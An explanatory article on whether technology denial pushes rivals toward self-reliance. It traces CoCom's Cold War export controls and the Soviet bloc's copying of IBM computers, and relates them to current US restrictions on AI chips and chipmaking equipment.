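# Technology denial and rival self-reliance, from Cold War CoCom controls to AI chip restrictions

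## What is technology denial, and how can it lead a rival to build its own?

Technology denial is the refusal by one or more states to let a rival buy a technology or the means of making it. Governments usually do this through export controls, laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how can leave the country or reach listed buyers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Since 2019 the United States has restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to a growing number of Chinese firms.

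A country may refuse to supply a technology in order to keep a rival behind, but the refusal may instead push the rival towards self-reliance, the ability to make a technology without inputs that an adversary could withhold. Even if the rival builds its own version, the refusal may not be the reason, because many governments want such industries anyway.

The question matters for AI agreements, such as the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), because a state that broke one might lose access to foreign chips. If that state then made its own chips in factories that inspectors had never seen, the penalty would have left them with no way to check on the state.

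### Products, tools and know-how

A state can deny a rival the finished product, the tools that make it, or the know-how for using those tools. The US list of controlled items covers all three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. A rival that cannot buy computers can try to build them, but if it cannot buy the machines for making processors, it has to build those machines first. If it has the machines but lacks the know-how, most of what it makes with them may be unusable.

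*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a Defense Science Board report to the Pentagon by a task force of American executives and officials, argues that know-how matters most. It ranks 17 ways technology passes between countries, with turnkey factories (plants the seller hands over ready to run), licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures at the top. Product sales and trade exhibits are at the bottom, since taking a product apart rarely reveals how to manufacture it. The report also singles out "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine in a production line where everything else is general-purpose. A country with a decent industrial base may need only that machine to start producing in quantity.

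Encryption only looks like a counterexample, because it involves a different kind of knowledge. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The task force had in mind the detail that engineers pick up over years of running a particular process, which one group has to teach another. Chipmaking depends heavily on this kind of knowledge.

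### What happens after a refusal

The first effect is delay. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of about two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, repeats his estimate with some caution. The US National Academies' 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest* described another intended effect, which is to make a rival that cannot buy technology spend its own money on research, including on dead ends that buying would have let it skip. But some of that money pays for laboratories and trained engineers, which the rival keeps.

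Building an industry takes years, and in the meantime a rival will normally try cheaper ways to get the technology. It can stock up before the rules take effect, or it can turn to diversion, the National Academies' term for shipment to unapproved users, either by smuggling or through a chain of re-exports that gets harder to trace at each step. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment of the chip controls as of late 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes both. Chinese chipmakers bought Dutch and Japanese equipment heavily before those countries' controls fully applied. Smugglers attached extra chips to circuit boards or labelled precision parts as waste, and one equipment executive complained of customers that changed their company names every quarter.

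The rival may also find another seller. By the 1980s, manufacturing capacity was spreading well beyond the CoCom members, which was one reason the National Academies concluded that export control "can be neither perfect nor permanent".

A rival can also make do with less. The London institute Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that Chinese AI developers have adapted to scarce hardware by writing more efficient algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, a company whose models compete with American ones at a much lower price. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Developers with plenty of chips can adopt the same efficiencies, so these don't necessarily close the gap.

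All these responses weaken the case for domestic production. A firm that can smuggle in enough good chips has little reason to buy worse domestic ones. Tighter restrictions give domestic producers more customers, but they are also more likely to block the machines and materials those producers need.

### Four routes to domestic production

Technology denial most directly helps a rival build its own industry by guaranteeing local producers customers. When the foreign product disappears, buyers who would never have chosen the local one have to take it. During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, Napoleon's blockade of British trade protected some parts of the French Empire much better than others, for reasons unrelated to their suitability for industry. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions added more capacity in mechanised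 cotton spinning. The buyer's side closed this market, so the episode is evidence about protection rather than denial by a supplier, but local spinners faced the same absence of British competition as they would have under denial. Governments can also be the customers themselves. The US military bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits produced in 1965, which Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, cite as one way the state helped a young industry learn to mass-produce.

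Scarcity also raises prices, and higher prices can pay for investment. After Nvidia limited Chinese distribution of its RTX 4090 graphics card in October 2023, some online shops in China charged around $5,500 to $6,900 for it, which CSIS described as triple Nvidia's price. That money went to whoever held stock, and a domestic producer benefits only if it has a close enough substitute to sell.

The state may come to see dependence itself as a danger and spend money to reduce it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this reasoning in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A dominant supplier can demand concessions worth up to what the buyer would lose without access. The buyer's government can shrink that loss in advance by subsidising a home alternative and restricting the foreign product, even though both make its economy less efficient. In the simplest version of the model,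 every country breaks with the supplier completely, which the economists regard as an extreme case. More usefully, they find that a supplier's power drops steeply once it loses full control. A supplier with 85 per cent of an input has much less power than one with 95 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere may be enough for a medium-sized country to get by. So a government can have good reason to fund a home producer whose goods are worse and more expensive than imports, even before anyone has refused it anything, if it expects a refusal.

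Finally, buyers who can still import may stop trusting the supply. A phone maker might design its next model around a local chip because a rushed redesign after a ban would cost more. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch call this "design-out" in a 2024 CSIS paper, summarised in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and warn that it takes away revenue that American firms use to fund research. It is hard to separate buyers' distrust from official pressure, since Beijing was urging Chinese companies to exclude American chips long before the present controls.

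### What a protected market can do for costs

Guaranteed customers matter most in industries where practice lowers cost. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which gives the fall in unit cost each time a producer's cumulative output doubles. Suppose a home producer has made 100,000 units, at a cost of 100 each, when a refusal hands it the domestic market. Protected sales then take its cumulative output to 800,000 units, which is three doublings. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 20 per cent:

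100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2

The producer ends at about 51 per cent of its first cost.

A realistic learning rate for chips is 20 per cent, the average that Irwin and Klenow (1994) found in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* across seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. Most of the saving comes from higher yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a product's life, as much as 90 per cent of output can be defective. With experience, the failure rate can drop below 10 per cent, so the same factory makes about nine times as many usable chips from the same material. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields and costs rather than to production volume alone.

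The example leaves out inputs that are also subject to denial. Suppose imported tools and materials made up 30 of the original unit cost of 100, a substitute costs three times as much, and the producer's own practice does not lower that cost. Unit cost then starts at 160. After the same three doublings it is about 126, well above the producer's unit cost before the refusal. If no substitute exists at any price, the producer never reaches 800,000 units.

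Knowledge from abroad is an input too. Using contract chip orders placed between 2004 and 2019, Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22 per cent when their model includes learning across borders. Without it, the estimate falls to 12 per cent, and to 4.5 per cent if experience with one generation of chips does not help with another. These lower figures are not forecasts for an isolated producer, and the evidence for cross-border learning is indirect. Late entrants start at lower prices than the pioneers did, but early subsidies might partly explain this. If isolation did cut the learning rate from 20 to 10 per cent, the producer in the example would end with a unit cost of 73 instead of 51.

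Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. South Korea's three big chip conglomerates, for example, made 22 separate technology alliances between 1983 and 1985, mostly with American firms.

### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Making one involves many of the inputs that a supplier could withhold.

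Chipmaking begins with design. Engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Around 2020, three US-based suppliers had about 85 per cent of the market for this software. Nvidia designs its chips but sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, usually Taiwan's TSMC.

The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. Each generation of manufacturing is called a process node and has a name in nanometres, such as 7 or 3. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Making lines 30 per cent narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, because each transistor shrinks in both length and width (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5).

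Lithography prints the pattern for each layer by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and can draw finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has sold EUV machines commercially, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China.

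A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have supplied most of this memory. The last step, packaging, mounts the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. A fault during packaging can ruin parts that worked on their own.

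Few firms can do any one of these steps, partly because of the cost. A single plant that China's largest foundry, SMIC, was struggling to equip in 2023 cost $7.6 billion. Experience is the other barrier. A newcomer starts with poor yields, while the leader has already learned how to improve its own, and foundries develop their processes with equipment makers and customers over many years. These barriers create chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut others off.

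### Would the rival have built it anyway?

It is hard to know whether a refusal caused a country to build its own version of a technology, because the country might have done so anyway and nobody can observe what would have happened without the refusal. It is also hard to know whether a refusal is what kept a rival behind. *Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union, but suggests that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread new technology may have mattered more.

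Napoleon's blockade is unusual because it allows a comparison between protected and unprotected countries. Juhász (2014), an earlier version of the paper, noted that as late as 1850 France and Belgium, both part of the Empire before 1815, had larger cotton spinning industries than Continental countries without that protection. Mechanisation was evidently not bound to arrive everywhere at the same pace. Modern cases rarely allow such a comparison, so each must be assessed with three questions instead: whether the programme was already under way, whether the gap with the leader narrowed or widened, and whether the separate system survived once buying became possible again.

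If a rival's programme already had money and staff before the refusal, the refusal cannot have created it, although it may have enlarged the programme or sped it up. China, for example, set up its main state fund for chips in 2014, five years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei.

The Defense Science Board expected a follower on the same technical path to catch up slowly with or without controls, because the leader has to work everything out for itself while the follower can also use what has become common knowledge. A narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence that denial backfired, unless it narrowed faster after the refusal. A rival's absolute progress is even weaker evidence. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in both the computing and the memory performance of Nvidia's chips, so a rival could improve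 every year and still fall further behind.

If a home industry survives after foreign supply returns, it was more than a stopgap, though a government that fears another refusal may keep protecting an industry that could not compete unaided. French cotton spinning survived after the blockade ended. Juhász found that the regions with more spinning capacity from the blockade years still had more mechanised spinning in the long run. They also had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the nineteenth century.

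## How did CoCom work, and what got past it?

CoCom was a committee of officials that met in Paris. The United States and six Western European allies set it up in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty, and the CIA's *COCOM*, a short background paper, calls it a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reports that West German officials thought a formal organisation would probably collapse, because some governments, notably the French, would not publicly admit to belonging.

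At first, American aid kept the committee together. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the US threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc. It never carried out the threat, which weakened as aid shrank and trade grew.

### Lists, exceptions and licences

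CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Every member had to agree to add or remove an item. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at about 150 in the 1970s. These counts are only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was, since a single entry could cover every computer above a certain speed.

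National governments issued export licences, but if an item was under embargo, the exporter's government first had to ask CoCom for an exception. Delegates met every week to consider these requests, and one objection was enough to block a sale. They approved nearly all requests. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Roughly half of the approved requests in the 1970s were for sales by American firms, largely because those firms made the computers that the Soviet bloc most wanted. Governments often settled the hardest cases privately without going to the committee, so the approval rate leaves those cases out. A member could go ahead after a refusal by claiming a national interest, but a State Department official could recall only about 12 such cases in 30 years.

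Each government enforced the rules under its own laws, and only the United States controlled re-exports. A French firm that wanted to resell an American product needed a second licence from Washington. Allied governments saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and many firms ignored the rule, according to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report.

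### Selling computers under supervision

CoCom began controlling computers in 1958, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). By the late 1960s British and American companies were competing to supply a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow. Mario Daniels's *Safeguarding Détente* (2022) recounts that Washington refused a licence for the American machine, Control Data's CDC 6600, in the summer of 1970. That November it also vetoed the British one, the ICL 1906A, which was only about a fifth as fast. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed to President Nixon, who gave way in May 1971 on condition that Britain check how the Soviets used the computers. Frank Cain, in the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, interprets such concessions as necessary to keep Britain in CoCom. Britain could sell its slower machines while Washington kept tight control of the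 faster ones.

Officials set the limits using a computer's processing data rate, a measure of its speed in bits per second. In March 1974 the United States raised its limit for simplified approval from 8 million to 32 million, and anything faster needed individual review. The largest Soviet computer, the BESM-6, ran at about 13 million. CoCom set the limit at 48 million in 1984, according to a July 1984 newspaper report, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. In 1990 it lifted controls on computers rated up to 275 million. *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin, 1990) compared these to an IBM personal computer, so the 1974 limit would by then have restricted ordinary office machines.

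Large computers also came with safeguards, conditions that applied after delivery. The seller's staff visited every month, and in some cases lived on site for years. The US embassy received records of the machine's calculations, which intelligence analysts could search for weapons work. Sellers limited the stock of spare parts, so that a computer would gradually break down if they stopped sending more. The Soviet Union accepted such terms in 1971, although it kept international nuclear inspectors out until 1986. Daniels attributes the difference to how badly it wanted the computers. The safeguards gave the West access it could not have expected to keep if it had stopped selling.

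Washington doubted that the arrangement would work for the Cyber 76, a Control Data computer meant for Moscow's weather centre. It was rated at 723.5 million bits per second, more than 16 times as fast as the IBM computer that Washington had approved for a Soviet truck factory. US government experts concluded that the Soviets could run weapons calculations undetected in bursts of a tenth of a second. Control Data replied that stealing even ten hours of computing a month would take 12,000 such bursts a day, which would show up in the logs. Washington refused the licence in June 1977. In 1971 its advisers had thought that diverting less than about a quarter of a computer's capacity would not be worth the Soviets' trouble. The new machine was far more powerful, but US-Soviet relations had also worsened. Control Data told Congress that the Soviets had never broken a safeguard agreement.

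### Why China faced different rules

During the Korean War, a separate China Committee, ChinCom, ran a tighter embargo against China than CoCom ran against the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential". Galeev and Sastry argue in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom was meant for a long contest with another superpower, while ChinCom was meant to punish China for its part in the war. Few people then saw China as a technological competitor.

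The members dropped the differential in 1957. At the end of the 1960s they introduced a narrower one, covering 42 items, to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme. By March 1975 only computers were left on it. By then the allies were competing for sales to China. In 1974 the French and Canadian branches of Control Data bid against each other to sell China the same computer for oil exploration.

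China would not accept Soviet-style inspections, but the Ford administration approved the French sale in October 1976. The Chinese importer agreed to have a technician on site for 18 months, without unrestricted access to the machine. A White House memorandum in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) acknowledges that the terms fell short of American safeguard rules and justifies the sale on foreign policy grounds. China had gone from stricter treatment than the Soviet Union to easier treatment in about twenty years, mainly because Washington's view of it had changed.

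### What got past the committee

According to a Commerce Department draft in the same CIA file, most diversions of goods to the Soviet Union took place in Western Europe, after the goods had left the United States with a valid American licence. European authorities investigated slowly and were reluctant to share what they found. The department thought that stopping illegal exports from the United States completely would require routine inspection of most industrial shipments, which it considered unrealistic.

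Between 1977 and 1980 a network run by Werner Bruchhausen, a West German, supplied the Soviet Union with American computers and chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors counted at least 13 export attempts from 1978 onwards, some through Switzerland or Austria, according to the Los Angeles Times article *West German 'Techno Bandit' Did 'Tremendous Harm,' Prosecutor Says*. Two associates were sentenced to prison in 1981, but Bruchhausen avoided arrest for four years. His company also sold the Soviets an entire chip factory, according to *The Technobanditry Debate*, also in the Los Angeles Times. But smugglers could hardly train the engineers who would run it.

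The next big case, in 1983, involved VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment. Physics Today's *The American Connection to Soviet Microelectronics* lists them among goods that reached the Eastern bloc through real and phony companies in Europe. Galeev and Sastry believe that this case and Bruchhausen's directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, though they do not estimate by how much. In July 1984 CoCom added a category for powerful minicomputers, which the Soviet military could use to design chips, as *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* reported at the time.

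In the worst scandal, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the Soviet Union between 1982 and 1984 with eight computer-guided machines for milling propellers, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. Norway's trade ministry had recorded the Norwegian share of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's had recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not restrict. The US government maintained that the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

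When the story came out in 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A 1988 trade law provided for sanctions against those involved. Wallerstein and Snyder write in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that the affair ended any serious chance of looser controls under President Reagan. Anger at Japan over trade probably contributed, since earlier diversions had provoked no comparable reaction.

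### What the Soviets did with their purchases

*Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, a 1982 American intelligence report, called the Soviet buying campaign "massive, well planned, and well managed". Much of the evidence came from a Soviet agent working for France, who had handed over Moscow's shopping list and the budget for each item. The list showed what the planners wanted, but Soviet archives give a less flattering picture of how they acquired and used it.

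Galeev and Sastry describe ministries, factories and intelligence departments outbidding each other for the same equipment. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer. Industrial ministries often asked several intelligence agencies to obtain identical machines. This wasted money and left the government with little control over where scarce computers ended up. A smuggled machine was therefore probably worth less to the Soviet Union than American officials feared, although the archives contain no figure for the loss.

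### Assessments at the time

The National Academies panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in 1987 and gave much of the credit to recent reforms. Members had stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and had later updated the control list. The panel considered trade through countries outside CoCom the system's greatest weakness, since few members checked on buyers there. It also criticised the rule that every member had to agree before an item was removed from the list, because one government could keep outdated goods on it and the others would then enforce the controls half-heartedly.

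A consultant to the panel estimated that the controls also cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, including lost sales to other Western countries. Some foreign manufacturers avoided American parts so they would not need US permission to sell their own products, though Wallerstein and Snyder call the evidence for this largely anecdotal.

McLaughlin, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to keep strict controls on the Soviet Union until its military shrank. He argued that superior American military technology had perhaps done more than anything else to win the Cold War. Even if he was right, export controls were only one source of that superiority, and the United States had started well ahead.

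Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told OTA that ending CoCom would make only a small difference, because the Soviet bloc had too little to sell in return for Western technology. Some Europeans also thought that embargoes encouraged Soviet self-sufficiency. The 1962 steel pipe embargo was an example. The United States arranged it through NATO because it expected Britain to object in CoCom. West German companies cancelled their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not join in. The embargo delayed a Soviet oil pipeline by only about a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Since other countries were still selling pipe, fear of another embargo may have contributed as much to that expansion as any actual shortage.

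### After CoCom

As the Soviet threat receded, CoCom cut its list of controlled civilian technologies by a third and then, a year later, by half, Tech Monitor reported. It closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Members agree on common control lists and exchange information, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's sale.

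The present chip controls therefore have no equivalent of CoCom's weekly meeting, where any member could stop a sale. The United States has to persuade the Dutch, Japanese and other governments separately. CoCom was in place before the Soviet Union had a large electronics industry, but Galeev and Sastry point out that the United States is building its current coalition when China already has one.

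The controls on AI chips also lack the kind of supervision that came with large computers in the 1970s, when Western engineers could visit a few Soviet computer rooms every month. AI chips are harder to supervise because they are small and companies sell them by the million. Galeev and Sastry cite two researchers, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, who proposed a registry of AI chips because American export officials do not know where the chips are after being sold.

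## Did CoCom make the Soviet bloc build its own computers?

Soviet engineers began work on their first computer, the MESM, in 1948, a year before CoCom existed. CoCom therefore cannot have started the Soviet computer programme, but it may have changed its direction. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies jointly built thousands of computers to an IBM design, and CoCom's embargo is one possible reason.

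### The early independent machines

The Soviet MESM computer was running by 1951, two years after the first British computer of its type and one year after the first American ones. According to Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, no other country in continental Europe had yet built a stored-program computer, the modern kind that keeps its instructions in memory. By 1953 the Soviets had put the STRELA into regular production and finished the large BESM-1, the first of a line of fast scientific machines. CoCom did not yet control computers. The Soviets had tried to buy ENIAC, a pioneering American computer, but they learned from the West mostly by reading its technical literature.

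The Soviets then fell behind, and Goodman thinks much of their isolation from the West was their own choice. Moscow's travel restrictions kept its specialists from meeting Western engineers, and other political restrictions kept foreign technology from spreading within the country. The Soviets also made poor use of what they could get. For example, the secrets of the transistor spread quickly among Western firms, but the M-220, the transistorised version of a computer that the Soviet military used, appeared only in late 1964. By then IBM had built more than 14,000 transistorised computers in its 1400 series. Goodman reasons that the military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them, so it must have decided not to. He infers this from what Soviet factories produced, and the military's own records might show something different.

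The Soviets also saw fewer uses for computers, wanting them mainly for scientific and engineering calculations. American firms that already sold cash registers and typewriters to offices found a much bigger market in business records, and the Soviet Union had no such firms. An early CIA paper attributed the Soviet industry's poor printers and card readers to years of neglecting business machines. The BESM-6, in production from 1965, was at least ten times as powerful as any other Soviet production computer until 1973, but slow memory and unreliable storage and printing equipment held it back.

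### Why the bloc copied IBM

By the early 1960s Soviet planners wanted computers for record-keeping throughout the economy, which called for an upward-compatible family, in which any program that runs on one model also runs unchanged on all the larger ones. A small railway yard could then track its wagons on a small computer and move to a bigger one as traffic grew, without rewriting its programs. Most Soviet computers could not share programs with other models. Sometimes even two computers of the same model could not, because users had to do their own repairs and had altered the hardware in the process.

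The first Soviet attempt at a family of compatible computers, the three Ural-10 machines, went into production in 1965. They were hard to program and badly suited to data processing, and the factory probably made fewer than 1,000 by 1972. IBM introduced its own compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended that the next computer family, called Ryad ("row"), copy the System/360's architecture. The new machines would use the same instructions and data formats, but their circuits could differ. Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, the project's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, describes the debate in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The commission's main reason was that compatible machines could run programs written for the System/360, on which IBM and its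 customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. The Soviet Union had little to lose by abandoning its own programs. The commission's chairman, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, said in 1969 that the country had about as much software in total as the United States had in about 1960.

The embargo came up in this debate mainly as an argument against exact copying. Some participants doubted that it made sense to reproduce a design when they could not rely on getting its documentation, and preferred to improve on it. RCA in the United States and several Japanese firms faced no embargo but, like the commission, chose IBM's architecture, because customers could then switch to them without rewriting their programs. IBM's stock of software gave followers good reason to copy its architecture with or without CoCom.

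The embargo had more influence on how the bloc copied. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that until the end of 1969 the government was considering licences from Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens. Their computers had a similar architecture, and the makers would have helped under a licence. But the foreign currency did not arrive in time, and political conflicts made any arrangement with Western firms unreliable. IBM's design had the most complete documentation, and ordinary Soviet bookshops already stocked translated IBM manuals. The government chose the IBM design in December 1969, and two leading supporters of the European option left the project.

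American controls ruled out a partnership with IBM itself. Without them, the Soviet Union might have bought a licence and received training along with the manuals, although it would still have been short of foreign currency.

By then Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined the project, and the computers were officially named the Unified System, or ES. The Soviet planning official in charge counted 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants.

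### Did looser controls change Soviet policy?

Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, gives the controls a larger role. She argues that Soviet policy changed mainly because the West loosened them. In the summer of 1967 Britain and France wanted to sell Czechoslovakia licences to manufacture computers. France was ready to go ahead without CoCom's approval, and the United States gave way to keep the committee together. On 30 December the Soviet government issued a decree on computing that Cappiello, following the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, calls the "make-or-take" decision. In her account, the Soviet government saw that Western technology was becoming easier to buy and diverted resources away from its own research, which made its progress depend on its adversaries' decisions.

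The dates only partly fit. The commission had recommended IBM's architecture in January, months before Washington's concession. Earlier signs of loosening could still have encouraged the recommendation, since by 1967 IBM had sold 1400-series computers to four East European countries. But Przhijalkovskiy remembers a debate about how to copy IBM under a strict embargo, which suggests the government did not expect easy access.

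The decree itself became available to researchers in 2025, and it planned for far more domestic production than acquisition of foreign technology. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, found that it called for about 1.75 billion roubles' worth of computing equipment from Soviet factories in 1968 to 1970, but set aside only 3 to 4 million roubles in foreign currency over the same years to buy samples of chipmaking equipment. It also ordered talks on foreign licences, but mainly for advanced peripherals, such as data storage and input and output devices. Officials had reason to want a big expansion, because the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, had reported that the country was 22 times behind the United States in the number of computers it produced and 65 times behind in their power.

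The expansion fell well short of its plan, which called for 24,300 computers between 1968 and 1975 and 40 new plants. By June 1969, a party official was reporting that funding was 2.8 times lower than promised. Bodrova and her co-authors accept that copying IBM gradually displaced Soviet designs, but they dispute that the decree ordered this. The decree's working papers remain closed, so nobody can yet check how much its drafters considered CoCom.

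Even if Cappiello is right about the motive, her account does not support the idea that denial made the bloc more self-reliant. In her version, the Soviet Union gave up original design when access to Western technology improved.

### How well the copying went

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the best contemporary technical assessment, concluded that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped Ryad's designers more than studying actual IBM machines. This fits the Defense Science Board's view that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it. With a manual, engineers can learn what a compatible machine has to do and then find their own way of doing it.

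The Soviet bloc took years to work out how to build its own versions of IBM's computers. IBM controlled its circuits with microprograms, sequences of very basic steps that carry out each instruction. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so IBM's microprograms were practically useless and the Soviets had to write new ones. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The adapted versions kept their commands in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

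Relying on published accounts of Western technology could also mislead Soviet engineers. The ES-1050, one of the larger models, used circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for a comparable number of components. Western journals had widely praised multilayer boards, but the CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had missed a later finding by American manufacturers that each extra layer meant more faulty boards. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked.

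The bloc did get a working family of computers out of all this, and in much larger numbers than before:

| Computer | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-20 and M-220 (Soviet) | perhaps 3,000 built | about 15 years, from 1958–59 | Goodman |
| Ural-10 family (Soviet) | probably under 1,000 built | 1965 to at least 1972 | Goodman |
| BESM-6 (Soviet) | over 150 built | 1965–77 | Goodman |
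| Ryad (Soviet bloc) | several thousand in use | by 1979 | Goodman |
| IBM 1400 series | over 14,000 built | 1960–63 | Goodman |
| IBM System/360 | over 35,000 built | by 1970 | Goodman |

An online forum post, *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, gives final totals of 355 for the BESM-6 and more than 15,000 for Ryad, with Ryad production continuing until 1998. These numbers are less reliable than Goodman's, but even the larger Ryad total is less than half of what IBM had built by 1970. The difference in pace was even greater. According to Cappiello, IBM was installing over 1,200 System/360s a month in 1967. At that rate, IBM could have matched the 5,800 computers of all kinds that the Soviet Union made between 1966 and 1970 in less than five months, with that one product line.

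The technical gap was widening too. The MESM had come two years after its British counterpart. In the mid-1970s, the CIA put the bloc about seven years behind in general-purpose computers. It expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of around 15 years. These figures are not directly comparable, since the MESM was a single machine and the later estimates concern products in general use, and the last figure is a forecast. Later evidence on components also suggests a widening gap. In the final part of *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Przhijalkovskiy writes that IBM and its Japanese rivals were using a type of large integrated circuit in 1984 that the bloc did not manage to mass-produce at any point during the third generation of Ryad.

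### Why the gap widened

The widening gap could mean that the embargo worked, but there are several other explanations.

Soviet planning gave computer factories poor incentives. A factory's most important target might be the number of processors it made, with peripherals a lower priority. A manager who beat the target by a wide margin could expect a higher one the next year. Introducing a new model meant finding new suppliers and retraining staff, and the manager could not raise prices to cover the risk. Military inspectors supervised the design of all Soviet ES computers, which may have made things worse. Przhijalkovskiy says this made the machines heavier, slower to develop and more expensive, although the military bought no more than a fifth of them. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, disagrees and thinks the military standards proved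 worthwhile.

Soviet computer makers also had little contact with users. IBM kept its customers by helping them use their computers, and their complaints gave it ideas for improvements. Soviet planners assigned each factory its customers, and the factory could mostly ignore them. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room with no air conditioning, where it overheated and stopped. The institute's machines ran for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. Goodman took this example from the Soviet press and presented it as one of the worst, but he also thought that the country was producing more computers than it could support, a problem that Western export rules cannot explain.

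The embargo probably did the most damage in microelectronics. Soviet engineers tried to copy a popular family of Texas Instruments chips exactly, but production problems forced them to change the circuits. The CIA judged from the result that Soviet chip processing was five to seven years behind. CoCom controlled chipmaking equipment, which the 1967 decree had set aside foreign currency to buy. The embargo made Western technology harder to get but did not cut it off. The CIA considered the technology the bloc had obtained, openly and secretly over 15 to 20 years, a major asset to its electronics industry.

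It also delayed the programmers. Levin recalls that in 1970 they had to travel to East Germany to use a suitable IBM computer, and that his institute in Moscow didn't have its first System/360, bought second-hand, running until 1971. That was more than three years after the decision to copy the System/360.

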